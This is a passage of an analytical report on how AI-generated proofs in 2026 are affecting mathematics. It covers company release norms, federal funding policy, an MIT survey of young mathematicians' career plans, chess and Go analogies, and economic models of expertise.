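The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) tried to influence AI companies directly. After OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details, the group asked mathematicians how companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. It published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September.

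The document opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers can't use. It then sets out what they should do if they carry on. When a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post a paper, submit it to a journal and give talks. When nobody understands it yet, the company should:

- search the literature and cite related ideas, even if the model found them independently
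- have a model write the proof in the style of an ordinary paper
- publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalise the proof as far as possible
- say how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve
- help pay for the work of understanding the result, through existing non-profit bodies that decide where the money goes.

The request to report failures is especially useful because readers cannot otherwise tell whether 200 solutions came from 250 attempted problems or 25,000.

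OpenAI's October release, a week later, met some of these requests. It disclosed how many problems the model had tried, and some of the results came with complete Lean proofs. But the model was internal. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts 722 manuscripts credited to "OpenAI" with no human authors. About half were unverified. Within days, OpenAI had revised fourteen, in addition to the three it withdrew because of a sign error. Liu also reports that a checking program he helped develop found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts in one test. He has an interest in that result, and the mistakes may be easy to repair, but the result supports the advisory group's case for careful checking before release.

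The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the group's central request. The criticism is fair against any claim that OpenAI followed the group's advice. Still, the release gave mathematicians much more to examine than the earlier announcement, which gave no details. How much the advisory group contributed to this improvement is unclear, because OpenAI already had many of the results and was under pressure to publish them.

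The Riemann proof in November went against the advice in another way when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released it without a conventional paper. The company did some of the explanatory work soon afterwards, but only after the announcement had made headlines.

### The White House report and research funding

Funders have the most power to change what mathematicians do, and the US government has used AI mathematics to argue for a different kind of reform. On 21 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, published *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a report on American research. He wants the system to "prioritize the individual scientist over legacy institutions", and recommends more grants that follow the researcher, faster decisions, prizes, and money for new kinds of research organisation alongside universities.

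Kratsios uses mathematics to illustrate how AI could change science. He describes a project to formalise the prime number theorem, a result about how common primes are. More than 20 people worked on it for 18 months and got stuck. In September 2025 a startup using AI finished it in three weeks, with about 1,100 formally verified theorems and definitions. He argues that computer checking lets strangers collaborate without relying on reputation, and that AI could reorganise any field where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

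The example shows how fast AI had become at formalisation, but it is weak support for moving money away from universities. Mathematicians had known how to prove the theorem since 1896. The startup could also build on the earlier team's progress and on Lean's library, which academics and volunteers had created. In most sciences, checking a result means repeating an experiment, which no proof assistant can do. Most of Kratsios's case, however, concerns paperwork, cautious reviewers and slow grants.

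He agrees with Doğan and the Harvard summit on one point, warning that AI will make it trivial to produce more papers and that paper and citation counts will become useless as measures of good science.

His report has more force than the mathematicians' declarations because a budget memorandum came with it. According to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report* (2026), federal research agencies had 90 days to submit plans to carry out the recommendations, and they must build the guidance into their 2028 budget requests. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 even as the government puts billions into AI for science. A mathematics department could therefore lose grants in the same years that participants in the Harvard summit want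 it to hire people for slower, more explanatory work.

### Enforcing and testing the rules

Each rule depends on somebody who can withhold something, such as publication, a job or money, and who can tell whether people have complied.

| Rule | Who can enforce it | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI statement in a paper | Journal editors | Whether there is a statement, but rarely whether it is true |
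| Disclosure by PhD students | Supervisors | Whether students can explain their work |
| Broader hiring criteria | Departments | Applicants' talks, writing and answers to questions |
| Pledges not to use AI | Fellow members | Public employment, but not private use of AI |
| Release rules for companies | Nobody outside the company | Only what the company publishes |
| White House budget guidance | The president's budget office | Agencies' plans and budget requests |

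Prize bodies can also enforce their rules, because they hold the money. The Clay Mathematics Institute's 2018 rules for the Millennium Prizes require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so nobody could collect a prize for a proof from autumn 2026 before autumn 2028. The rules predate AI proofs, but the wait gives people time to understand a proof, and a company can't shorten it by publicizing the result.

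Journals can't detect a false statement about AI use by inspecting the paper, because an honest author and a dishonest one can submit identical papers. The Harvard summit's advice that departments give less credit for proofs AI produced easily could make this worse, because it would give authors a reason to hide their use of AI from journals that ask about it. Tao's rule that authors must be able to give an expert-level talk avoids this problem, because it tests what they understand regardless of which tools they used.

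Most of these measures are too new to have been evaluated. De Bie's count covers one week and two fields, but it provides a baseline for judging Springer's rule. If other publishers act later, researchers could compare the change in Springer's journals with the change elsewhere over the same months.

Authors might publish more statements without being more honest. An anonymous survey of authors in the same journals could help to measure honesty. If 60 per cent of them admitted using AI for mathematics but only 40 per cent of their papers disclosed it, authors would be hiding AI use in about a third of the papers that involved it.

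## What early-career mathematicians plan to do

Few graduate students and postdocs have permanent jobs, so they have more at stake than the professors who have led most of the debate about AI. In September 2026 three doctoral students at MIT, Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, surveyed their department's mathematics students and discussed the answers in an open letter to the department. They then sent other universities a second survey with more questions about how people use AI and whether its wider ethical problems trouble them.

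The second survey was open from 17 September to 8 October, and 268 people from nearly 60 institutions replied. About 85 per cent were graduate students and the rest postdocs (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*). Most were pure mathematicians, and most worked in the United States, with others in Canada, India and Europe.

### Lower motivation and doubts about academic careers

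Of the 266 people who answered the question, 186 (69.9 per cent) said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The table adds results reported in Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026).

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer | People answering |
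|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | Lower: 69.9% | Higher: 9% | 266 |
| Motivation to do research | Lower: 77% | Higher: 10% | 263 |
| Effect of AI on getting a tenure-track job | Harder: 76.3% | Easier: 6.9% | 262 |
| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 54.8% | Like it: 31% | 230 |

Radar Digital reports that 81 per cent of respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 per cent had decided to. That is 17 to 21 people, depending on whether the 8 per cent is of all respondents or only of those who had considered a change.

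Many of the early-career mathematicians surveyed use AI even though they don't enjoy it. Of the 227 people who listed their uses, 85 per cent used it to search the literature, 68 per cent to look for mistakes, 54 per cent to prove specific results and 13 per cent to generate complete proofs. One respondent would prefer never to use AI but felt competitive pressure to, and promised to obey any limits the whole field agreed on.

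Of 181 people with subscriptions, 62 per cent paid at least part of the cost themselves. Departments or universities paid for 23 per cent, supervisors or research groups paid for 20 per cent, and 12 per cent had free access from an AI company. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article on the survey, says about 17 per cent of respondents paid 200 dollars a month for ChatGPT Pro out of their stipends. That probably overstates what respondents paid themselves, because Brandenberger and colleagues asked separately which models people used and who paid.

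Of the respondents, 76.5 per cent would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Romero counts 86 who would be very unhappy and six who would be very happy.

### Reasons for leaving and for staying

Some respondents feared for their jobs. One compared $2,000 of AI use for a professor with $40,000 a year for a postdoc, and did not trust administrators to choose the postdoc. Another asked how hiring committees would recognise a talented applicant whose papers an AI system could reproduce. Senior mathematicians had proved their ability before AI systems could do this.

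Others expected to enjoy the work less. One said they would rather leave mathematics than do the "maximum AI" version of it. Another compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. The bridge was safe to cross, they said, but "I've never touched the rock walls of the valley with my own hands".

In *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (Anonymous, 2026), a doctoral student wrote that they had decided to leave academia after finishing because they felt the profession was turning into "something I did not sign up for", not because of job security or AI's superior ability. Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*, urged professors to read the letter, saying that many students think the same way.

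Some of the survey's respondents were hopeful. One was relieved that publishing new results might count for less, because this could improve teaching and end the pressure to publish constantly. Another had never cared much about being first: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." A third thought mathematicians were grieving and would feel better with time. Other respondents had tried AI and found it useless for their research.

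Students were also hearing advice to quit mathematics while they could. In *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) answer that advice in stages, starting with whether people will still earn a living from mathematics. Kontorovich says they will, even if AI surpasses them at almost every technical task. But he and Koberda are both professors, and a student could accept the argument and still doubt that there will be enough jobs.

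### Little appetite for proof digestion

Terence Tao and others hope that mathematicians will find new work in digesting proofs. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people would still want a mathematical career if such work, for example giving talks, writing surveys and contributing to textbooks, became their main creative task. More than half said no, according to DeepTech.

This is surprising at first, because respondents' favourite parts of mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. But someone can want to understand mathematics without wanting a career explaining proofs found by other people or machines. Several respondents also thought they understood a proof best when they had struggled to find it themselves.

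One respondent noted that most advocates of proof digestion already have tenure, and could not imagine anyone funding it on a large scale. Another disliked the word "digestion" and blamed AI companies for spreading it.

The answers don't rule out Tao's plan. The question described a future in which digestion was the main creative task, so people who said no might still accept a job that combined it with research and teaching. But departments can't assume that young mathematicians will welcome the change.

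### Limits of the survey

Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check, not a rigorous study. They distributed it through colleagues, departmental email lists and group chats, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. If people whose plans had changed were more likely to respond, 69.9 per cent is too high:

true share = 0.699 / (0.699 + r × 0.301)

Here r is how many times more likely these people were to respond than everyone else. If they were twice as likely, the true share would be 54 per cent, and if three times as likely, 44 per cent. Those figures would still be worrying, but they would not support a headline about seven in ten young mathematicians.

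Respondents also reported only whether their chance of staying in academia had risen or fallen, so a student who went from 90 to 85 per cent counts the same as one who went from 90 to 10. Many people with doctorates in mathematics leave academia even in ordinary years, so some of those whose chances fell would have left anyway.

The timing could have biased the answers in either direction. The survey opened nine days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, when many mathematicians were angry, so some may have become calmer since. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of problems on 6 October, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Opinions can go out of date quickly. In March, a doctoral student advised others in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) not to worry too much, but added that the advice might be out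 of date for later readers.

On 24 October Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol opened another questionnaire, which also asks about people's positions in the research community and the economy (Hagen, 2026, *Informal questionnaire for researchers*). The answers could help explain why a postdoc and a professor react differently. However, the answers are public, so people looking for jobs may be less frank than in the anonymous survey.

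### Research cuts and evidence of departures

Both AI and US federal funding cuts threatened young mathematicians' careers. In 2025, before AI had settled any of the famous problems of 2026, the National Science Foundation was cutting the budgets of its existing mathematics institutes, though it launched a new one for computer-aided reasoning. Some American universities also admitted fewer doctoral students that year because of federal cuts.

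AI probably explains most of the answers behind the 69.9 per cent figure, although the question did not mention AI and some people may have been thinking of funding. The question came in a survey about AI and asked about the previous couple of months, when AI had changed much more than the funding outlook. The two threats also overlap, since almost 70 per cent of respondents worried that money for mathematics would move to private AI laboratories, according to DeepTech.

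Applications to doctoral programmes would be better evidence than stated plans, but it is too early for them to show much. Most students who started in autumn 2026 had applied the previous winter, before the year's major proofs. The first to apply after those proofs still face deadlines in December and January, and will start in autumn 2027. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, on the website of Washington University's mathematics department, suggests that a drop in graduate enrolment may be five to seven years away, but applications could fall much sooner. The number of new doctorates would take longer to fall, because an American PhD usually takes five or six years.

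Even a sharp fall in applications could be due to the cuts in federal funding. Canadian and European universities depend less on American grants, so a similar fall there would be stronger evidence that AI was the cause. American chemistry departments are another useful comparison because they also rely on federal money, but AI has not solved as many of the central problems in their field.

Advertised jobs are also hard to interpret. Departments need people to teach calculus whether or not AI can prove theorems, and DeepTech expects this demand to protect young mathematicians for a few years. A department could keep advertising jobs while giving new staff less time for research.

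The best-known moves to AI companies are by established mathematicians such as Jacob Tsimerman, who joined OpenAI's safety team. These moves are weak evidence of what new PhDs will do, since companies have far more reason to recruit a Fields medallist. In the survey, one respondent was considering AI safety, and another wondered about studying something more applied. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* describes a meeting of about 40 people at OpenAI in August, where Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, one of the organisers, discussed several possible futures for mathematics. In one, hundreds of people work together on a problem, as software engineers do. That might employ more people than the traditional model, though it would not suit someone who entered mathematics to work alone.

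### The loss of beginner problems

Doctoral students usually learn to do research by starting with a small problem, such as a special case of a known theorem. A good supervisor chooses one that is new but probably within reach. The student gets stuck, tries other approaches, and may produce a first paper to present at seminars and show to employers.

One respondent's first paper began when an older graduate student needed some simple but tedious calculations to extend an earlier result. The older student then mentored the respondent for the rest of their PhD. The respondent admits that AI could now do the calculations easily, but urges mathematicians to keep giving such projects to students.

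A student can still learn from a problem that AI could solve in an hour, just as undergraduates learn from exercises with known answers, but building a career on such problems is much harder. Several respondents feared that someone using an AI system would publish before they did, and one said it was no longer possible to publish partial results because a full solution might soon follow.

Longer projects carry more of this risk. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that someone will solve a student's problem with AI:

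chance that the problem is still open after m months = 0.95ᵐ

If a project has a 5 per cent risk of being overtaken each month, the chance that it has not been overtaken is 90 per cent after two months, 54 per cent after a year and 29 per cent after two years. The 5 per cent is invented, and the real risk must vary greatly between fields, but even a modest monthly risk becomes large over a two-year project. One respondent had already lost the incentive to work on at least two projects. Another, a student, was afraid to discuss unfinished work and so lost the advice that colleagues might have given.

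AI can also tempt students to avoid struggling through problems themselves. One respondent sometimes asks it to explain arguments step by step, and each time finds it harder to work through the next one alone. Another gets stuck less often but has overlooked a few obvious ideas, because a list of five suggestions makes it tempting to stop looking for a sixth. Similarly, AI helped the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists while they used it but did not clearly improve their results afterwards.

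Other students think they are learning faster. One no longer has to wait to meet a supervisor to resolve a question about a paper, and another spends less time on details and more on the overall structure of an argument. These are all self-reports, and students can misjudge how much they have learned.

Some supervisors are making the problem worse. Respondents said they had asked for human guidance and been told to consult AI. Several professors had sent one respondent AI-generated proofs to check, and the respondent felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker".

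### Changes to doctoral training

More than half of respondents thought their department was not doing enough about AI, according to DeepTech. One called theirs "flailing". Senior mathematicians had begun to respond, and 24 met at Harvard on 17 and 18 September to discuss doctoral programmes. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) offers its recommendations as a starting point for each department, and thanks a panel of graduate students and postdocs for their views. The larger Harvard summit in October made training and funding early-career mathematicians one of its top recommendations.

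Several proposals rely on students explaining their work in person. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, suggests that doctoral candidates should defend their definitions, their examples, the structure of their proofs and any work they did with AI. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, recommend more oral examinations and mentoring. They also propose research labs where people think together and check AI's output carefully.

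An oral examination can show whether a student understands a proof, but it can't give them the experience of finding one. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) would therefore keep independent problem-solving in the PhD, alongside skills such as crediting sources and communicating partial understanding. Departments could keep beginner problems available to students by accepting a student's own solution in a thesis even after AI has solved the problem. They control who gets a doctorate, so they could do this without waiting for journals to accept such work. But other universities might not value it when the student applies for a job.

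Some supervisors are already changing their practice. At Purdue, Rivera has required PhD students to disclose their use of AI. *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), by a group of researchers in symplectic geometry, accepts AI as a tool but insists that mathematicians decide which questions matter.

These measures cost little compared with permanent jobs. In October the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepTech says the programme will fund workshops, checks of AI-assisted results and work on common standards. It will also give grant recipients access to models and computing power, which could help students who now pay for their own subscriptions. A commenter on Tao's blog calculated that the whole sum would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and most of it is for other things.

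## Whether chess and Go are good guides for other professions

Computers have beaten everyone at chess for decades, yet people still play it, so many conclude that other experts will be fine too. The psychologist Tom Stafford makes a good case for this view in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. He points out that chess became more popular than ever after Deep Blue's victory. The best engines now have ratings above 3600, against a human record of 2882, but people still enjoy playing and admire the effort champions put into their skill. He expects live music and human-written novels to survive for similar reasons.

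As reassurance about jobs, the argument needs four premises:

1. People kept playing chess.
2. People could still earn a living from it.
3. They could do so because audiences value human performance.
4. The people who pay for other experts' work also value human performance.

Stafford mainly argues that meaningful activities will stay meaningful, which could be true even if nobody paid for them.

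### What the record supports

People kept playing chess, and its online audience grew enormously. Go is a weaker example because it has lost many players in Japan, though that decline began long before AlphaGo. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence* argues that engines have undermined the core value of chess, which for most people is enjoyment and exercising their intelligence. Player numbers don't measure enjoyment, but the article's argument is hard to reconcile with so many people choosing to play.

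It is less certain whether chess still provides a living, and it never provided one for many people. In *On chess and mathematics*, Häggström (2026) draws on his experience as a mathematician and Swedish national master to compare the two fields. He reports that fewer than 100 players are often said to earn a decent income from prizes and appearance fees. Several thousand more get by on a mixture of prizes, coaching and writing. Without similar estimates from before 1997, we can't tell from these figures whether the profession held up. When a team-mate urged him in the late 1990s to work harder at his chess, Häggström declined because mathematics was similarly enjoyable and also paid well.

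There is much better evidence that audiences value human performance. Engines play stronger games than grandmasters, and anyone can watch them for free, but chess fans hardly care which engine wins. According to Häggström, they want to see Hikaru Nakamura's reaction when Magnus Carlsen unexpectedly sacrifices a pawn. The argument is weakest where it extends from chess to other professions.

### Paying for a result or a performer

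In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* (2026), the programmer Fernando Borretti rejects the comparison with chess. He wrote it in August, the day after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. He argues that chess is self-contained, so a better engine doesn't help anyone predict a planet's orbit or design a drug. Mathematics does help with such things, so a machine that does it better and more cheaply is useful to a great many people. Häggström likewise argues that neither the engineers who build a bridge nor the people who cross it care who proved the theorems behind it. He thinks taxpayers support even pure mathematics mainly because mathematics as a whole is so useful.

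Mathematicians would struggle to attract a paying audience. *Despair Born from Progress* points out that novices can follow an elite chess game even if they could never have found the moves, but they can't follow mathematics at the frontier. Häggström compares the problem to public subsidies for opera, which many taxpayers already resent. A beautiful new proof has an even smaller audience than opera, because often only specialists in the same subfield can appreciate it.

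But experts can keep their jobs without an audience, as radiologists have so far. Borretti expects firms that keep people involved in the work to lose out to firms that don't. That is plausible where buyers are free to use the machine's work without having a person check it, as many translators' clients are, but buyers don't always have that freedom, as radiology shows.

*Math after AI* (2026) gives another reason to keep human researchers. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, which later became essential to cryptography. Applications can take decades to appear, so a government that replaced mathematicians with machines would not know for a long time what it had lost. This is a good argument for keeping some mathematicians, but it doesn't show that a country needs as many as it has now.

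### Keeping machines out

Chess can offer a human contest only because organisers can keep engines out of the playing hall. They can't watch correspondence players at home for months, so they allow engines there. Häggström describes the 2022 world correspondence championship, in which 17 players were due to play 136 games. One of them, Aleksander Dronov, died during the event, and his opponents received wins in his ten unfinished games. All the other 126 games ended in draws. The players who received a win therefore shared the title:

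15 × ½ + 1 = 8½ points, against 16 × ½ = 8 points for the six other surviving players

The ten champions differed from the rest only in that they had not finished their games with Dronov. Häggström considers this form of chess dead in spirit, although people still play it.

Research mathematics is much closer to correspondence chess than to a tournament, because people work on it for months in private. Unlike chess players, who start each game afresh, mathematicians build on earlier results. *Math after AI* asks whether the "AI-free" papers that some mathematicians want could cite work that used AI. If they couldn't, the mathematicians writing them would have to do without a growing share of mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis.

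Chess players also lose very little by excluding machines. A federation that bans engines has no reason to fear a rival that allows them, because few people want to watch engines play. By contrast, a university that banned AI from its research could fall behind one that allowed it.

### Learning from the machine

Chess and Go players have learned a lot from programs that outplay them. Stafford cites Strittmatter and colleagues' 2020 study of 125 years of professional chess. The share of moves that matched an engine's choice rose throughout, and the rise began to accelerate with players born after about 1980, who could learn with strong engines when young. These players also had online opponents and large databases of games, so engines may not explain all of the acceleration.

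Dahlgren suggests in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* (2026) that mathematicians may be able to learn in the same way. The chess engine Stockfish is far stronger than any person, but experts find only a few of its moves surprising. Dahlgren therefore expects people to understand most AI proofs too. The Riemann proof, which came later, was a severe test of this prediction, but people and AI systems soon produced much shorter accounts of it, so Dahlgren may still turn out to be right.

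Chess is a poor guide to how hard machine proofs will be to understand, however. A chess player who sees a surprising move already understands the board and can test the move by playing on. A proof may depend on hundreds of unfamiliar ideas. Borretti expects AI to go so far beyond current mathematics that nobody could reach the frontier in a lifetime of study. *Math after AI* replies that people have always coped with complexity by inventing better abstractions, which is how undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics. But people made those earlier discoveries, so this history is only weak evidence about whether people will understand what machines discover.

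Learning from a machine also has different benefits in chess and mathematics. A chess player who studies with an engine gets better at beating other people, which is what sponsors pay for. A mathematician who studies an AI proof gains understanding, but an employer who only wants theorems could still use the AI instead.

### Work for beginners

Chess beginners have never had to produce anything new. A child can still win an under-10 championship even though a phone could beat every player in it, and engines give children extra practice. But doctoral students in mathematics usually have to solve a problem that nobody has solved before.

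Hadari and Koberda (2026) argue in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that AI differs from earlier aids to thinking because it can do the tasks through which previous generations became experts. They warn that if the traditions that train people disappeared, we couldn't assume AI would restore them. Universities could follow chess and judge students only against each other, but employers may still compare graduates with AI.

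### How long the change took

Chess players had far more time to adjust than Go players or mathematicians.

| Field | Early serious defeat | Clear machine superiority | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Thought beats David Levy 4–0, December 1989 | An engine's rating passes the human record, 2006 | 16 to 17 years |
| Go | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, and a stronger version follows, 2017 | About 2 years |
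| Mathematics | AI solves problems that had defeated experts, April and May 2026 | Disputed, but AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | 6 to 7 months to the Riemann proof |

The date when machines overtook humans at chess depends on what counts as superiority. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 2006 instead of 1997, because winning one short match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. In 2006 the engine Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above Kasparov's record of 2851. The two ratings come from separate lists, so the date is approximate. A program first played at beginner level in 1957, so machines took about 49 years to go from that level to surpassing the best humans.

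For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts the same climb at more than 30 years, ending in 2017. That October a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. For Ke to have been as strong as the October version, he would have needed roughly an 89 per cent chance of beating the May version in any one game. He had just lost to it three times in a row:

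0.11³ ≈ 0.13%

A player that strong would lose three straight games only about once in 750 matches.

Dahlgren describes how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. In December 2025 people, some with little mathematical training, began posting AI solutions to problems that Paul Erdős had left open. The first few solutions turned out to be in older work already. By January, AI was finding new proofs, and in April it first solved a problem that experts had seriously tried and failed to solve. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had proved a weaker result in his PhD, compared the proof's first step to AlphaGo's move 37. OpenAI announced its unit distance result on 20 May, exactly six months before the announcement of the Riemann proof.

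Mathematics has no rating list, so people still disagree about whether AI is superior. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* described AI models as nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. That month, *The Month AI Conquered Math* quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. The article imagined a later model solving the Riemann hypothesis in 2027, but Claude and Levent Alpöge did it that November. AI is now clearly ahead at settling famous problems, but it is harder to measure whether it is better at choosing questions and building theories.

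The pace of change matters because training takes years. A chess player who was 15 when Levy lost was over 30 when engines passed the human record. A doctoral student who started in autumn 2024, soon after AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was only beginning a third year when the Riemann proof appeared. Go is the better comparison for speed, and its history since AlphaGo is less reassuring than that of chess.

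Machines also kept improving after they overtook people. AI Impacts gives the top engine's rating in July 2020 as 3558, 656 points above Rybka's in 2006. By the usual rating formula, the older engine would score about 2 per cent against the newer one. A role that depends on people still being slightly better at something may therefore be short-lived, as it was for people in human–engine chess teams.

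### Mathematics as sport, business and art

Mathematicians also differ in what they want from the subject. Rado Kirov, in *Three Cultures of Math* (2026), treats it as a sport, an economic activity and an aesthetic experience, and expects AI to affect each differently.

As a sport, mathematics is a race to solve hard problems and have one's name attached to them. Kirov thinks this sport has no future, because AI is "the ultimate doping" and nobody can ban it. Chess survived as a sport, and supervised mathematics contests such as the Olympiad probably could too, but nobody can supervise years of research. Kirov also worries that the public, who know mathematics from films about lone geniuses, may think the whole subject is dying.

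Most funding depends on the economic case for mathematics. Kirov fears that engineers and scientists will go straight to AI for new mathematics, though in May this was still largely hypothetical. Departments could then lose the interest of funders as well as the people who wanted a place in history.

Kirov hopes that the aesthetic side is safe, and as a hobbyist enjoys having an AI teacher available at any hour, but admits that this optimism comes more easily to someone whose career doesn't depend on mathematics. Borretti doubts that pleasure is enough. He still writes software for fun, but finds that AI has spoiled the community around it. People who used to discuss programming languages now discuss how to manage AI agents, and he wonders whether anyone would use a new language if he designed one. He thinks very few people can keep up an activity for long without feeling useful or recognised.

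Chess is consistent with his view, because amateurs have opponents, clubs and ratings that engines haven't replaced. People who do mathematics for pleasure would need something similar, such as seminars where they explain proofs to each other.

Dahlgren is more hopeful about careers because AI has brought mathematics unprecedented attention and funding, which Dahlgren likens to the effect of Deep Blue on chess. AI companies may also need experts to digest their proofs. But the chess boom came more than 20 years after Deep Blue and had other causes. AI systems also did much of the work of explaining the Riemann proof, though Dahlgren, writing in the middle of the year, could not have known this.

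Mathematics could outlast the profession in its present form. According to *Math after AI*, states began paying for pure research only in the seventeenth century, and the mathematician Pierre de Fermat worked in law. The paper predicts that teaching will remain important and says funding could change again. This offers some reassurance about the future of mathematics, but less to someone looking for a research job in 2027.

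Hadari and Koberda argue that human mathematics deserves support even if it has no audience and produces no useful theorems. They consider an extreme future in which people can no longer contribute to the frontier, even with AI's help. They argue that institutions should still help people flourish, and that taking part in intellectual life is one way to do so. They see training for that life as a kind of apprenticeship that each generation must pass on, so the present one should not let it die out. They accept that this doesn't require today's departments or journals to survive. A government could also accept the whole argument and still pay for far fewer mathematicians.

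### Which part of the job the machine does

The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT have a test that doesn't depend on a profession's resemblance to chess. They ask whether a machine takes over the easy part of a job or the expert part. In *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), they treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and assume that each worker must be able to do every task that machines don't. If a machine does the easy tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it does the expert tasks, more people can do the rest, so employment rises and pay falls.

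Computers took over a lot of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping, and the problem-solving that remained needed training. Inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled tasks and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
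|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, and scored the expertise of each task by how rare and specialised its vocabulary was. Leaving out differences between broad groups of occupations, their estimates for a decade are:

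change in log wage = 0.175 × E + 0.334 × T

change in log employment = −0.510 × E + 1.430 × T

Here E is the change in average expertise, in standard deviations, and T is the proportional change in the number of tasks. If average expertise falls by 0.1 standard deviations and the number of tasks stays the same, wages fall by about 2 per cent and employment rises by about 5 per cent. But if the job also loses a tenth of its tasks, wages fall by about 5 per cent and employment by about 9 per cent. Losing expert tasks therefore raises employment only if the total number of tasks does not fall too far.

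This is only a tendency, and it doesn't reliably predict what will happen to any single profession. On their own, changes in expertise accounted for only 3.5 per cent of the variation in wage growth and 2.3 per cent of the variation in employment growth. The theory also assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do, but employment in a few occupations, such as telephone operators, collapsed. The data end in 2018, before AI could write an essay or a proof.

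Translation broadly fits these estimates. Machines took over the expert task of writing the first draft, and pay fell, but jobs also disappeared because many clients no longer needed a translator. Chess players are a special case because they are not allowed to use engines during a game. The theory applies better to commentators, who no longer have to work out for themselves who is winning. That may have helped popular broadcasters who are not grandmasters, though being entertaining probably matters more.

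For mathematicians, the prediction depends on which tasks they still do. If AI searches the literature and fills in technical details while people devise theories, as Yu Deng expects, the remaining work will need more expertise, and there might be fewer mathematicians with higher pay. If AI also devises the theories and mathematicians mainly teach and check results, more people could do the job and pay would probably fall. Universities could also separate teaching from research by hiring some people only to teach.

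New kinds of work might help. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 per cent of American workers in 2011–2023 held types of jobs introduced since 1970. Such work pays more because it needs new and scarce expertise. Explaining AI proofs could become work of this kind, but it would pay well only as long as few people could do it and no machine could do it cheaply.
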